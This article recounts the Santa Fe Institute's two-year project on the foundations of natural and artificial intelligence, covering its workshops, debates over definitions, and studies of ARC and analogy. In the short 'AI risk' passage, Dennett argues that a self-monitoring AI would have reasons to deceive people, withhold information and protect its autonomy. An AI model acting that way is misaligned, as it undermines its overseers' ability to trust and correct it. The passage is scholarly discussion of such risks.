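# The Santa Fe Institute's Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems project

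## Why the project was started and how it was planned (2018–2020)

Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems was a two-year planning project at the Santa Fe Institute (SFI), an independent research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems such as economies, ecosystems and brains. The computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Melanie Moses ran it from October 2020 to September 2022 with funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency that pays for basic research. They wanted to bring AI researchers together with biologists, psychologists, philosophers and social scientists to ask what intelligence is and what AI researchers could learn from natural intelligence. They planned to use the answers in a proposal for a much larger research institute. The project held six workshops in 2021 and 2022, and the organisers published reports on four of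 them.

### The problem

The project began from an old puzzle about which tasks are hard for computers. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years of evolution to perfect seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing how hard they are. Chess programs later beat grandmasters and then the world champion, but computers still lacked the everyday competence of a small child. In their report on the first workshop, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell cite Moravec's remark to explain why the project was needed.

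The organisers believed that AI was being held back partly by "foundational weaknesses in how intelligence itself is understood", according to the project's overview in the Santa Fe Institute's *Artificial intelligence*. Several successful AI methods imitate nature, including neural networks and evolutionary computation, which solves problems by repeatedly varying candidate solutions and keeping those that do well. The organisers thought these methods often relied on an outdated and shallow understanding of the natural systems they copied. A better understanding might also provide better measures of AI than speed and accuracy, such as robustness to noise or the ability to cope with a new environment.

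The project was based on the view that machine learning was failing because something basic was missing, which more data and larger networks would not supply. Researchers at the time disagreed about this, and there was a serious case against it, because machine learning had advanced enormously without much theory. The NSF itself, in the call for proposals that led to the grant, described the field as "as much an art as a science". If scale was enough, a science of natural intelligence would still be interesting in its own right, but AI could do without it.

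### The 2018 workshop on the "barrier of meaning"

The project traces back to a three-day meeting at SFI in October 2018, which Mitchell organised with the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song. Its title, "Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning", came from the mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash that barrier. Thirty people attended, from AI, robotics, psychology, animal behaviour, information theory and philosophy. The NSF gave $20,000 and the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* $12,000, with further support from SFI.

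According to Mitchell (2020), in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, everyone present shared the intuition that AI systems lacked humanlike understanding and that this made them brittle. A deep network could fail on inputs only slightly different from those in its training. But nobody could define "understanding", so the participants listed its "correlates", the things that seem to go with it in people and animals:

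- Infants have, at birth or soon after, some core knowledge of how objects behave, what causes what, and what other people are up to.
- People and most animals can extrapolate. They form abstractions (general concepts drawn from particular cases) and use analogy, carrying a lesson from one situation to another with the same structure.
- Perception is active: an animal looks for the information it needs, and what it finds guides where it looks next.
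- Understanding includes causal models of the world and also of one's own thinking, which is how a person knows that a piece of information is missing.
- Thought may depend on having a body. Mitchell describes this one as controversial.

One participant turned the list into a test. A machine that understands "jump" should be able to jump when told to, point out who else is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, avoid hitting the ceiling, and jump gently when people are near.

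The participants also questioned how researchers set up machine learning. Much of its theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from a single distribution. Human teaching breaks that assumption, apparently to good effect. A developmental psychologist at the meeting gave the example of the exaggerated speech that mothers use with babies, which over-represents sounds near the boundary between two speech sounds. Babies pay extra attention to these edge cases and generalise from them readily. Researchers also trained each system for one experiment and then dropped it, so nothing pushed the systems towards concepts that would carry over to another task.

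Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which researchers compare systems, drew the sharpest criticism. AI systems had quickly passed human scores on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a text, but question-answering in general remained very hard for them. The Winograd Schema Challenge, whose designers had tried to rule out "cheap tricks", turned out to contain subtle statistical regularities that a program could exploit. Some participants wanted many small, short-lived tests, and others wanted to give up benchmark competitions altogether. The criticism was sound for those datasets, but if a critic can always attribute a high score to tricks, some other kind of evidence has to show when a machine does understand. The meeting did not settle what that evidence would be, and Mitchell lists "How do we know if a system is 'actually understanding'?" among the questions still open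 at the end.

Mitchell concluded that understanding is ill-defined but seems fundamental to robust, general intelligence, and that progress on it needs several disciplines working together. She added that sciences often manage with ill-defined central concepts, such as "gene" and "force". One participant was more sceptical and argued that anyone who thinks understanding is a single general process should provide evidence from neuroscience and cognitive science. The thirty participants already agreed before the meeting that machines lacked understanding, so their agreement is not independent support for the claim. The meeting's more lasting results were an agenda and a group of people that included Moses and eight of the eleven collaborators whom the project later named.

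### The grant

A year later, on 8 October 2019, the National Science Foundation (NSF) posted a call for proposals that offered a way to fund a longer effort, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019). The NSF expected to fund between one and six full institutes, each receiving between $16 million and $20 million over four or five years. It would also award about eight planning grants of up to $500,000 each over up to two years. A planning grant pays for workshops, partnerships and preliminary research to prepare a proposal for an institute, but it doesn't guarantee that the institute will be funded.

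The planning track suited SFI because its proposals could address any area of AI research within the programme's scope. Proposals for a full institute had to fit one of six themes, such as trustworthy AI, the foundations of machine learning, or AI for agriculture, and none of these was the nature of intelligence. Planning proposals were due on 30 January 2020. By April, SFI was listing Mitchell's application among its recent proposals in a newsletter that opens with *A Message from SFI Vice President for Science* (Santa Fe Institute, 2020).

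The NSF approved it as award 2020103, for $499,918, which is $82 under the ceiling. Grantome, a website that republishes federal grant records, gives the period as 1 October 2020 to 30 September 2022, and Mitchell, in *Curriculum Vita*, records the same sum and years, with herself as principal investigator and Moses as co-principal investigator. The award abstract sets three goals:

1. to map out the research themes, questions, methods and applications of the prospective institute, and the infrastructure it would need;
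2. to build collaborations and do preliminary research;
3. to plan how the institute would deal with the wider AI community, and its programmes of education and outreach.

The main product was to be "a detailed blueprint for an envisioned AI institute". Workshop reports and teaching materials would come out along the way. Moses told the Santa Fe Institute's news service before the first workshop that the organisers hoped some of the participants would join the full proposal as investigators or staff. (Both leaders did later join an NSF-funded AI institute, though Brown University leads it.)

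### Themes and people

The abstract and the project's website give the same five research themes:

1. *A taxonomy of intelligence across disciplines*: how different fields define and study intelligence.
2. *Development and life history of intelligent systems*: how abilities grow and change over a lifetime.
3. *Concept formation, abstraction, and analogy*.
4. *Collective intelligence*: problem solving that arises from the interaction of many parts, as in an ant colony or a market.
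5. *Evolutionary and co-evolutionary intelligence*.

The second, third and fifth themes continued discussions from 2018. Collective intelligence was new as a heading and a natural choice for SFI, whose core subject is the behaviour of many interacting parts. The role of the body, prominent in 2018, had no theme of its own, but the last workshop covered it.

Mitchell had worked on abstraction and analogy since her doctorate, for which she built Copycat, a program that makes analogies. She became a full-time professor at SFI in 2020. Moses, a professor at the University of New Mexico, models biological systems and applies the results to computing, especially to robot swarms. Tyler Millhouse, a postdoctoral fellow at SFI, studied what machine-learning models can reveal about models in science and in the mind. SFI lists eleven collaborators on the project's website. They include the developmental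 psychologist Alison Gopnik; the evolutionary computation researchers Stephanie Forrest and Risto Miikkulainen; Bruno Olshausen, who studies the neuroscience of vision; and SFI's president, David Krakauer. The other six are Jessica Flack, Mirta Galesic, Chris Wood and David Wolpert, all of SFI; Garrett Kenyon of Los Alamos National Laboratory; and the mathematician Nihat Ay.

### How far the aim was a unified science

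The planning documents describe a more modest aim than finding one theory that covers brains, ant colonies and computers, though the word "foundations" could suggest such a search. The first theme is a taxonomy, which sorts views without having to reconcile them. The description of the opening workshop, in the Santa Fe Institute's *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, refers to "extremely diverse perspectives" within SFI's own community. The organisers asked each speaker to define "intelligence" or "intelligences", which allowed for more than one kind. According to SFI's announcement of the meeting, the goal was to start collaborations between disciplines, and nobody expected to settle what intelligence is.

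The team clearly also had a broader aim. On the website, they describe science as "far from a principled understanding" of the properties of intelligence and of the mechanisms that produce it in nature, and they wanted to bring that understanding closer. The case for the project also depends on different kinds of intelligence having something in common. If an ant colony and an infant share only the word "intelligence", there is little reason to expect that a lesson from either will improve a machine. The organisers treated whether this common ground exists as a question for the workshops to explore.

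### The six workshops

The pandemic closed SFI's offices to ordinary meetings in March 2020, and at least four of the six workshops took place online. This was a loss for the institute, whose vice president for science, Jennifer Dunne, counted bringing people together in person among its "key superpowers".

| Dates | Workshop | Report listed on the project's site |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 March 2021 | Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems | Yes |
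| 21–23 July 2021 | Frontiers of Evolutionary Computation | Yes |
| 31 August–2 September 2021 | Collective Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems | Yes |
| 28 February–4 March 2022 | Real Patterns in Science and Cognition | No |
| 30 March–1 April 2022 | Can Algorithms Bend the Arc Toward Justice? | No |
| 12–15 April 2022 | Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence: Implications for AI | Yes |

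The programme only partly matches the five themes, since no listed workshop has a title about development or analogy. The project covered analogy in print instead. According to the NSF's publication repository, the award supported Mitchell's 2021 review, *Abstraction and analogy-making in artificial intelligence*.

"Real Patterns in Science and Cognition" was a meeting for philosophers, with scientists also invited. Millhouse organised it with Daniel Dennett, Don Ross and Steve Petersen. The title refers to a 1991 paper in which Dennett asked when a pattern is really there and when an observer has read it into the data. Drawing on information theory, he answered that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a point-by-point listing. The organisers' outline, in the Santa Fe Institute's *Real Patterns in Science and Cognition*, extends the idea to models in general.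 An economic model may capture something true about an economy even if no agent in it corresponds to an actual person. It is hard to tell which details of such a model to take literally, and the outline leaves that question for the meeting.

Afterwards Millhouse told the Santa Fe Institute's news service that four speakers from different disciplines, himself included, had all talked about coarse-graining, or simplifying complex data so that the important structure shows. Only one of those talks dealt directly with real patterns. The examples ranged from social dominance among primates to machine-learning datasets. This convergence is one organiser's impression, and there is no workshop report to check it against. A second NSF grant, for research on testing abstraction and analogy in AI, helped pay for the meeting. In 2026 Millhouse, Petersen and Ross published a book on the same subject,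 *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, though it is not clear how much of it comes from the workshop.

"Can Algorithms Bend the Arc Toward Justice?" was less closely related to the five themes. Moses, Mitchell, the computer scientist Tina Eliassi-Rad and the law professor Sonia Gipson Rankin organised it with a working group on algorithmic justice that SFI shares with the University of New Mexico. It dealt with algorithms that influence decisions about bail, loans, jobs and medical treatment. The nineteen speakers and moderators included the computer scientist Michael Kearns, the mathematician Moon Duchin and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, then working in the White House science office. It was probably connected to the grant through the NSF's interest in trustworthy AI, a phrase that the award abstract echoes.

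The Santa Fe Institute's *Can algorithms bend toward justice?* (2022) is the fullest account of the discussion, and mainly describes a clash of definitions. Computer scientists use narrow, exact definitions of fairness that they can write into a program, but these miss much of what lawyers, philosophers and the public mean by justice. The article also mentions regulation, incentives and feedback loops that might break down existing biases. It is dated 30 March, the day the three-day workshop opened, so it is better evidence of the programme than of any outcome. In a surviving recording of one panel, Kearns and SFI's Cristopher Moore discuss fairness to groups versus individuals, and the risk scores that some courts use before trial. Class Central, a directory of online courses, lists the recording as available on SFI's YouTube channel.

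### The reports as evidence

The main public record of the other four workshops is the reports by Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell. SFI closed at least the first and last meetings to the public, so outsiders mostly know these talks from the organisers' accounts. In the first report, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell say that they summarise what each speaker said and then pick out the themes that emerged.

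Such a report is good evidence of what the speakers argued and what the organisers thought important. It is much weaker evidence that an experiment mentioned in a talk came out as described, and the speaker's own published work is a better source for that. The common themes in a report may never have been a consensus among the participants, because the organisers chose the speakers and had a proposal to write, and the participants did not vote on the conclusions.

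## The first workshop's definitions of intelligence, and the work on analogy (March 2021 onward)

Fifteen researchers spoke at the opening workshop in March 2021, and their definitions of intelligence conflicted mainly on whether skill at a single task counts as intelligence and whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal model of the world.

### Mitchell's five fallacies

Mitchell opened the meeting with a talk on why people keep predicting faster progress than AI delivers. According to the organisers' report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, she blamed five mistaken assumptions:

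1. Narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI, so a better chess program is a step towards a machine with everyday human intelligence.
2. Tasks that people find hard are hard for machines, and tasks that people find easy are easy for machines.
3. Words such as "reading", when people apply them to a program, describe what the program really does. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics" in 1976.
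4. Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could extract common sense from data with little interaction with the world.
5. Intelligence can exist in a pure form, free of the biases, goals and limits of any particular creature.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) is the written version. It lists only four fallacies, because it treats "pure" intelligence as part of the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell calls the belief that narrow AI is on a continuum with general AI the "first-step fallacy", a term she borrows from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, an early language model (a neural network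 trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next). She agrees with Dreyfus that the obstacle to getting from narrow to general AI is common sense.

Her own tentative definition of intelligence had three parts. An intelligent system has a model of itself and its surroundings that it can simulate to form expectations. It can affect the world by moving objects or changing what others think. It can also abstract from particular cases and apply what it learns to analogous ones.

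### Whether skill at one task is intelligence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished competence from comprehension, since many animals, even insect larvae, do things competently without understanding the purpose. He defined intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". An agent in the real world has many rules of thumb, none of which works everywhere, and intelligence is choosing well among them. Choosing is slow, so he thought it was often sensible to follow one rule automatically and watch for signs that it is failing.

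David Krakauer was more willing to call narrow competence intelligent. He defined intelligence as acquiring representations and rules, often from other people, that make a problem easier to solve. His evidence came from competitive Rubik's cube solvers. A blindfolded solver has to memorise the whole cube, while a sighted solver can choose moves from a partial picture of it. The sighted method needs a more complicated set of rules, but solvers can store those in long-term memory and practise them until they are automatic, and they make fewer errors that way. Krakauer called the result "learned incomprehension", as when a tennis champion can think about strategy because the strokes no longer need thought.

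Mirta Galesic objected to using humans as the standard for intelligence. Pigeons do better than people at a version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors after a game-show host has opened a losing one, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons are more intelligent. She proposed treating intelligence as the fit between a creature's set of strategies and its environment. Researchers would list the strategies, describe environments by features such as predictability, risk and the presence of others to copy, and measure which strategies succeed in which environments. This definition is the easiest of the group to test, but it gives no measure of a creature's intelligence until someone specifies the environment.

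Alison Gopnik described different kinds of intelligence at different stages of a human life. Any learner has to divide its time between exploring, which may turn up a better strategy, and exploiting the best one so far. Programmers often start a learning system with a lot of exploration and reduce it gradually. Gopnik argued that evolution has done something similar by giving humans a long childhood for exploring and an adulthood for exploiting. In old age, people also take on a caring role. Grandparents are less able to use their knowledge themselves, but they can pass it on to children, who are best at learning. In several species, a longer immaturity goes with higher adult intelligence, as her account would predict.

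These differences affect what counts as progress in AI. A chess program is intelligent under David Krakauer's definition but not under Dennett's or Mitchell's. Stephanie Forrest, one of four speakers on collectives and evolution, doubted that anyone could define "intelligence" properly.

### Whether intelligent behaviour needs an internal model

The sharpest dispute was over what happens inside the animal. Bruno Olshausen argued that perceiving means building a model of the world. In a classic experiment, people looked at a picture that is hard to make out and drew what they saw. At first they drew abstract shapes. Once they had recognised the figure, their drawings were quite different and easy to recognise. The picture had not changed, so the difference came from how their brains interpreted it.

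Olshausen's other cases involved much smaller brains. A jumping spider looks over its surroundings and plans a route to its reward, while a simpler animal might only react to what is in front of it. A fruit fly has no sense organ for direction, so it has to work out which way it is facing from vision, balance and the sense of its own body's position, separating the direction from everything else in those signals. Theorists had suggested that neurons connected in a ring could hold a heading, and in 2015 researchers reported that a doughnut-shaped structure in the fly's brain does this.

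John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, replied by describing early experiments on decapitated frogs. Such a frog would still wipe an irritant off its skin with a leg, and when the experimenters amputated that leg, it used the other one. He attributed such behaviour to a "control policy", which links states of the body directly to movements that serve a goal. People can also create new policies, which he called "intelligent reflexes", by turning spoken instructions into automatic skill. A juggling teacher, for example, explains a few crucial steps, and the learner practises until the explanation no longer matters. Some stroke patients can sign their name but cannot compose a simple sentence, which suggests that the brain keeps such reflexes separate.

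The two men were partly arguing about the word "model". John Krakauer wanted to reserve it for something that an animal uses to simulate or predict, because otherwise every control policy would count as a model. By that standard the fly's compass is a doubtful case, since holding a heading is not running a simulation. The spider is a stronger candidate, because it seems to have the route in some form before it sets off. The frogs support a narrower conclusion, that flexible and well-aimed behaviour does not prove an animal is using a model. This matters for testing AI, since a system with enough good reflexes could pass many tests that people take to require understanding.

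The discussion ended without agreement on which behaviours need a model. Olshausen also expected that AI would do better than ordinary deep networks if it had more realistic neurons and an explicit way of separating the factors in a scene, though the leading systems of 2026 are still deep networks.

### AI risk

Dennett advised against building the kind of agent that his definition describes. A system that could monitor itself and switch strategies would have reasons to withhold information, deceive people and protect its autonomy, because these help with almost any goal. He proposed that AI systems generate candidate solutions and that people evaluate them and choose. But he warned that people readily attribute beliefs and intentions to anything that seems to act for itself, and may then defer to it. He therefore argued that designers should avoid making AI seem human and should make its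 limits plain.

The sociologist James Evans had a working example of this arrangement. His team used the content of scientific papers to predict which materials researchers would find to have a given property. Adding data on coauthorship improved accuracy by 100–300%. The team then retuned the system to suggest promising hypotheses that human researchers were unlikely to reach, and left people to confirm them.

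Moses thought the danger lay in intelligence itself. Humans extended their intelligence through teaching and institutions, and teams of scientists used what they had inherited to improve lives and also to build weapons that threaten everyone. She thought AI could be dangerous without being alien or far more intelligent than people. David Wolpert was more concerned about speed. He expected superhuman intelligence to arise from many AI systems interacting on the web, and pointed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading sent share prices plunging within minutes.

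Mitchell is more sceptical than Dennett about one kind of risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that any level of intelligence could go with any final goal, and imagined a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. Mitchell objects that in humans, intelligence, emotions, desires and common sense form one integrated system, and that it is "not at all clear" that anyone can separate them. But her evidence is about people, and Bostrom was making a claim about what minds are possible. Dennett's worry also doesn't depend on separating intelligence from the other traits, only on an agent that has goals and can plan.

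### What the organisers counted as agreed

The organisers reported broad agreement that intelligence takes several forms and that different fields need different definitions. The speakers also generally accepted that social networks matter to intelligence, that general intelligence involves a higher-order ability to choose among mental tools, and that evolution is the only process known to have produced it in robust form. They did not settle whether psychologists' division between fast, automatic and slow, deliberate thinking is sound, which mechanisms underlie which behaviours, or how far intelligence requires conscious comprehension.

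People can easily agree that there are many kinds of intelligence, because nobody has to give up a definition. The planned taxonomy remained a collection of views, with little basis for choosing which of them should guide the design of a machine.

### How Copycat makes an analogy

Mitchell took up analogy at the August 2021 workshop on collective intelligence, where she presented Copycat, the program from her doctorate. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, give an example of the kind of problem it handles: if abc becomes aabbcc, what does def become?

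1. The program starts with a network of concepts, such as "group" and "reversal", that might describe what is in the strings.
2. Many small agents, each a piece of code with a narrow job, search the strings in parallel and partly at random. One may propose that aa, bb and cc are groups, while another proposes aab and bcc.
3. The proposals compete. Once the pairs look plausible, other agents become more likely to look for groups and rules that fit them, such as "double each letter".
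4. A number called the temperature controls how random the search is. It is high while the agents' findings fit together badly, and it falls as a coherent picture forms, so the search narrows.
5. The program settles on the doubling rule and applies it to def, which gives ddeeff.

No single agent finds the answer. In a harder case, abcdef becomes cbafed, and the agents must detect that the string has two halves and that the rule reverses each one.

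A member of the audience asked whether the program could learn its network of concepts. Mitchell thought automatic methods of writing programs might help, but said they were still limited and needed a lot of search. Another asked what letter puzzles have in common with recognising a real situation, such as someone "walking" a dog while riding a skateboard. She answered that both require the solver to redescribe a past case in terms that fit the new one. She suggested that architectures like Copycat's might also help with a newer test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

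### Testing abstraction with ARC

The AI researcher François Chollet published the ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which one rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rules draw on notions that people acquire very early, such as objects, small numbers and containment. In one study, people averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

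In 2024 a competition offered $600,000 for a program that scored above 85% on a private set of ARC problems, and the best entry reached about 54%. Soon afterwards Chollet tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in text before answering. At its high-effort setting, o3 scored 88% on a similar set. The breakthrough on ARC therefore came from a large language model using a lot of computing power rather than from an architecture like Copycat's.

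Mitchell had by then begun checking what such scores mean. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of her 2025 keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes her work with Martha Lewis on letter-string puzzles. Other researchers had reported that GPT-3 matched people on these. Lewis and Mitchell gave people and several GPT models the same kind of puzzle with an altered alphabet, which either had some letters in a different order or used symbols such as % instead of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models, which are now several generations old, did substantially worse.

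*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles about 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside". The team gave the models the grids as arrays of numbers and as images, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. The people in the comparison saw images.

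| Solver | Grids as numbers | Grids as images | Images, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

When o3 was given the puzzles as numbers and could use tools, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size and then by the arbitrary code numbers for their colours. When the puzzles were given as images, however, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of them but solved only 29%.

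The comparison with people is uncertain because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those rules had missed the intended concept, which is an extreme assumption, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. Nobody has tested whether people who saw only numbers would take the same shortcuts.

In *PotARCin* (September 2026), Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested what else a model can do with a rule besides applying it once. They set five further tasks: write a program for the rule, sort valid from invalid examples, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On ARC's 400 public training puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right grid 84–89% of the time. These three models and two Chinese ones passed all five further tasks on only 21–58% of those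 puzzles, depending on the model, and on 1–8% of 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand.

Part of the drop occurs because five tasks give more chances to fail than one. To account for this, the team retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles it had passed, using either five different tasks or one task repeated five times. The different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, modestly more than the 20.2% for the repeated task. There is also no proper human score for comparison, because the team did not measure how often a person passes all five tasks. It kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it. Most of the models ran at low effort.

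In the newest study, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) judge the models' capacity for abstraction more favourably. They built a generator that combines a scene, a way of picking out objects and an action to perform on them, and used it to make 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They tested only models with publicly downloadable weights. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids overall, with 83% on puzzles about centres and 33% on counting. Every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

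The team also examined the models' internal representations and found that puzzles involving the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, cluster together even when their rules and scenes differ widely. Puzzles that share a concept such as "inside and outside" cluster much less. So the models have formed stable abstractions, but these mostly don't match the concepts the puzzles' designers had in mind.

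### Narrow progress and general intelligence in 2026

Mitchell's 2021 paper quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as an example of optimism. He had predicted that within decades computer programs would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries, but the discoveries came sooner. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, only three years after the company announced that its models were good at grade-school mathematics. The solution took them 88 hours.

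This counts against the way Mitchell applied the first-step fallacy. Deep Blue and Watson did not grow into general systems, but GPT-3 belongs to the line of work that produced the general-purpose models of 2026. One could defend the principle by arguing that GPT-3 was never narrow, because predicting text on every subject is a broad task, but the principle would then be much less useful. A forecaster in 2021 needed to know which systems were real steps toward general ones, and the principle gave no way to tell.

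Her point that what is hard for people is a poor guide to what is hard for machines has held up better. She had listed complex mathematics among the things that are relatively easy for machines, so a great mathematical result is little evidence of common sense. The results for o3, which is no longer a current model, fit the same pattern. It scored higher than people on grids of numbers but failed almost completely on pictures of the same grids.

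A critic in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* disputes some writers' argument that artificial general intelligence has already arrived, particularly their claim that intelligence does not need a body.

Mitchell has changed her emphasis. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, an interview with Riley (2026), she said that AI had taken off surprisingly fast. She also agreed that individual humans "aren't that general" and credited their generality more to living among other people. If so, even humans may not have the single general mind at the end of the supposed continuum. Mitchell still thought that language models lacked the models of the world and the capacity for analogy that a system needs to deal with novelty.

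By August, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she was describing AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. She argued that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it and should adapt those psychologists use with babies and animals. Both statements predate the Navier–Stokes result. In their September study, she, Beger and Yi make the same argument and conclude that even the original ARC is not fully "solved" as a test of abstract skill.

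## The workshops on evolution and on collective intelligence (July to September 2021)

Speakers at the first workshop had broadly agreed that evolution is the only process known to have produced robust general intelligence. The July workshop was about what biological evolution has that evolutionary computation lacks. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, say that simulated evolution is attractive because the programmer doesn't need to know fully how to build an intelligent agent. They also warn that natural selection only looks simple. It has always acted on complicated bodies in rich environments, and a program that copies selection alone leaves those out.

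### Six differences from biology

A typical evolutionary algorithm stores each candidate solution as a string of values, such as the connection strengths of a neural network, and makes new candidates by recombining the best strings and changing a few values at random. It needs only a score for each candidate, not the right answer, so engineers can use it to look for designs that nobody has thought of.

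Miikkulainen and Forrest, both collaborators on the project, compared evolutionary computation with biological evolution in *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation* (2021). The workshop started from the six differences they listed.

| Feature | In nature | In evolutionary computation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-endedness | Each innovation becomes a building block for later ones, with no end point | Only beginnings |
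| Major transitions | Single cells formed many-celled bodies, and some animals formed societies | Programmers have to build each new level themselves |
| Neutral change and drift | Mutations that are useless or slightly harmful can persist and later prove valuable | Strong selection removes most of them almost at once |
| Several goals at once | Feeding, mating and protecting the young all affect survival | Programmers usually list the goals and measure each one |
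| From genes to bodies | Genes act through a long development that the environment influences | The string usually specifies the solution directly |
| Co-evolution | Many species adapt to one another | A few populations interact under fixed rules |

Miikkulainen and Forrest expected more computing power to help with open-endedness, multiple goals and co-evolution. They thought programmers would have to imitate biology more closely for neutral change and development. Major transitions were harder still, because biologists can describe them but can't yet explain how they happened.

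The biologist Mike Lynch explained how population size affects evolution. In a small population, a few chance deaths can wipe out a useful gene, so a mutation needs a larger advantage before selection will reliably spread it. Selection in small populations also fails to remove slightly harmful DNA, which helps to explain why mammals carry more surplus DNA than bacteria do. Programmers control population size, so they could test these effects directly.

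The computer scientist Darrell Whitley presented methods that were not based on biology. They apply when a solution's score is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few of its bits. A program can then calculate which single changes will improve a solution, instead of trying changes at random. It can also combine two good solutions to move directly from one local optimum to another. These methods have worked on large scheduling and routing problems. One participant remarked that many such improvements had made evolutionary algorithms less like biology and removed other interesting properties of evolution. The case for copying nature more closely therefore depends on how much a researcher wants those properties, especially open-endedness.

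### Stanley's mazes

Ken Stanley, who led a team on open-endedness at OpenAI, wanted an algorithm that would keep producing new things. A programmer can reward novelty directly, but nature does not, since an organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, tested whether a constraint as simple as that could be enough. The version that Stanley described at the workshop combined three mechanisms:

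1. *Co-evolution.* A population of mazes and a population of maze-solving agents evolve side by side, so a change in either one creates new opportunities for the other.
2. *A minimal criterion.* An agent may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one agent solves it. The fastest agent gets no extra reward, and a maze that nobody can solve leaves no offspring.
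3. *A cap on use.* Only a limited number of agents can earn the right to reproduce by solving any particular maze. The agents therefore can't all settle on the easiest one. This mechanism was a later addition.

In the 2017 experiment, a single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes through them, and the mazes became more complex as the run progressed.

One participant objected that a well-designed evolutionary algorithm should not need a special mechanism to enforce diversity. Stanley largely agreed, but said that the criterion and the cap let diversity emerge without rewarding it. Another participant suspected that the variety would eventually run out. Stanley replied that diversity was only a stand-in for what he really wanted, a steady supply of interesting solutions, which is harder to define. He also conceded a major limit, which is that the mazes will always be mazes,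 however varied they become. Living things can change the conditions of life, as when photosynthesis put oxygen into the atmosphere. Aleksandra Faust of Google suggested letting simulated organisms make lasting changes to their surroundings, so that their descendants would face new conditions.

### Rivals, living robots and the idea of computation

Una-May O'Reilly of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied competition between evolving programs. Such competition can fail in several ways. Two rivals may cycle, each returning to an old strategy that its opponent can no longer beat. A program may become so specialised against one opponent that it loses to any other. Or one side may become so dominant that no small change helps the other, which then stops improving.

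Her remedy was to place the competitors on a map and let each one meet only its neighbours. Good strategies then spread slowly, so different ones have time to develop elsewhere, and a strategy must beat many local variants before it can take over. O'Reilly's team tried this on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Spreading a population of both kinds of network over a map substantially reduced the usual failures.

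Josh Bongard of the University of Vermont worked on "xenobots", small clusters of animal cells, such as skin and muscle cells. A program evolves arrangements of cells in a physically realistic simulation, and the researchers then build some of them from real tissue. The xenobots often behave as they did in the simulation, partly because the cells already have abilities from natural evolution. However, building them is laborious, and many of the evolved designs can't be built.

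Bongard concluded from this work that physical systems often organise themselves, as water does when it forms a branching river delta, and that engineers should see what such order can do before adding computation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and asked whether computation is the right metaphor for intelligence at all. He pointed out that nobody finds it useful to describe a rocket engine as computing, and that our idea of computation grew out of a particular human skill, following rules with symbols.

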